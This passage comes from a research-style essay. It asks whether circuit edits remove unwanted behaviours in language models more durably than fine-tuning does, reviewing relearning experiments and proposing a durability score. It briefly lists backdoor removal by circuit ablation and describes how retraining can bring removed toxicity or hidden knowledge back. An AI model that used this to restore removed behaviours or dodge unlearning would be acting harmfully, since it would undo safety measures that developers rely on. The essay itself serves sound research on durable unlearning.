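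Distillation could also remove the need to keep an edge mask in place, since a mask generally can't be built into a transformer's weights. A developer could run the model with the mask on and train a new, unmasked model to imitate it. The new model would still learn any unwanted behaviour left in the masked model's output, so distilling GPT-2 after 12 cuts would pass on most of its toxicity. A developer could also damage only the located circuit before distilling, which might take less compute than damaging the whole model. Neither idea seems to have been tested.

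### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) identified vectors in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic words, then applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two possible continuations. The training made the output much less toxic but left these vectors almost unchanged. Small changes spread across the model had shifted its activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. Making the vectors easier to trigger brought the toxicity back.

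Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities instead of changing them. They used small models whose abilities they knew in advance. An ability that seemed to have disappeared often returned after a little training on a related task. This could also explain why Deeb and Roger found the invented birthdays easier to remove, since a thin addition should be easy to remove.

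The best argument that circuit editing is durable is that changing the paths behind a behaviour leaves less of it to recover. Fine-tuning may leave those paths intact and only counteract them, as the extra node R does to the two paths in the toy network. The argument is weaker for some circuit edits. An edge mask leaves all the weights intact, so it changes the model even less than fine-tuning does. Training only a located circuit may also produce a bypass, if the circuit consists of the parts that read information out.

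Nor does fine-tuning always do worse when researchers test it. In the experiments on athletes' sports, it was competitive with the lookup edits.

### Which circuit edits have faced a relearning test

Most claims that editing a circuit removed a behaviour don't include a test of whether the behaviour returns after further training. The table lists the closest evidence for each main approach.

| What the edit removed | Further training afterwards | Result |
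|---|---|---|
| Athletes' sports, by training selected components | On half of the forgotten facts | Lookup edits lasted longer than causal-tracing edits, but not clearly longer than fine-tuning |
| Planted personal details, by training the known weights | On other people's details | More durable than other methods for email addresses, but not for numbers |
| A capability confined to a chosen part during training (gradient routing) | On a small part of the forget set | Removal reported as robust |
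| Place names, by pruning neurons | On the original task | Almost full recovery in DistilBERT |
| Recurring mathematical errors, by training MLP rows (RESCUE) | Only on repairs of other errors | Accuracy on earlier repairs fell by at most eight points |
| A gender cue in biographies, by ablating features (SHIFT) | Only of the linear classifier, with the ablation on | The cue did not return |
| Toxicity and social bias, by ablating edges | None known | – |
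| Sycophancy and gender bias, by training heads | None known | – |
| Hazardous knowledge, by resolving circuit conflicts (CLUE) | None known | – |
| Backdoors, by ablating a circuit | None known | – |
| Behaviours gathered by condensation, reversible fine-tuning or sparse adapters | None known | – |

Only the sports edits, the planted details and gradient routing have been put through anything close to a proper relearning test. The first two concern facts, and gradient routing sets the location during training instead of finding a circuit afterwards. Lee and colleagues cite gradient routing among the studies that use resistance to retraining as the main test of unlearning. The pruning experiment retrained the model on the whole task, and RESCUE's later repairs did not push the model back towards its old mistakes. In the biography experiment, the language model's weights stayed frozen, so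 it could not learn to encode gender in another way.

No study seems to have retrained a model after cutting the circuit for toxicity, bias or sycophancy. The experiments on condensing circuits suggest that further training might soon undo a mask used alone. In those experiments, training a small adapter after each round of ablation usually restored the task through the remaining edges. Each round ablated only the least important edges, whereas removing a behaviour would mean cutting more important ones, so the behaviour might be harder to restore. But cutting 12 edges still leaves 11,599 others through which further training could restore it.

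### A fair test of durability

To compare durability, a researcher should first adjust each edit until the behaviour is equally rare on new prompts, including reworded ones. RESCUE's circuits often worked much worse on reworded problems, so matching the edits only on the original wording could make the comparison unfair. The edits should also leave the model with similar general ability. A badly damaged model may relearn the behaviour slowly because it learns everything slowly, which would make the edit look more durable than it is.

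Every edited model would then go through the same relearning test. Three details matter:

- **All weights must be free to change.** Someone who retrains a public model has no reason to keep a developer's frozen parameters frozen.
- **Each model needs several learning rates.** One that suits fine-tuned models may be too low to reverse a circuit edit. Deeb and Roger recovered information even from a model designed to resist fine-tuning once they had searched widely enough over the training settings.
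- **An edge mask needs two tests.** With the mask on, the test shows whether training can find another route. With the mask off, it shows what a person with the weights can recover, which is everything.

The comparison also needs a model that never had the behaviour, since some of what looks like recovery is new learning. For toxicity or social bias, this means training a small model from scratch on filtered text, as Lee and colleagues did with English and Korean. They score durability on a scale set by two reference models, and the same idea works here with ordinary fine-tuning as the zero point. If b is how often the behaviour appears after retraining, then

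durability = (b after fine-tuning − b after the circuit edit) / (b after fine-tuning − b in the model that never had it).

Suppose the behaviour returns in 60% of replies after removal by fine-tuning and 45% after removal by the circuit edit, and a model that never had it learns to show it in 20%. The circuit edit then scores (60 − 45)/(60 − 20), or about 0.38. A score of 1 would mean that the edited model picked up the behaviour no faster than a model that never had it. A negative score would mean that the behaviour came back more after the circuit edit than after fine-tuning.

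The researcher should measure the behaviour after different amounts of retraining and compare the whole curves. A single measurement isn't enough, because any model will learn the behaviour if it is retrained for long enough. Two of the tests on edited facts couldn't distinguish between the methods because the retraining was too weak or too strong. A separate run on harmless, unrelated text would show whether the behaviour also returns when a user fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose.
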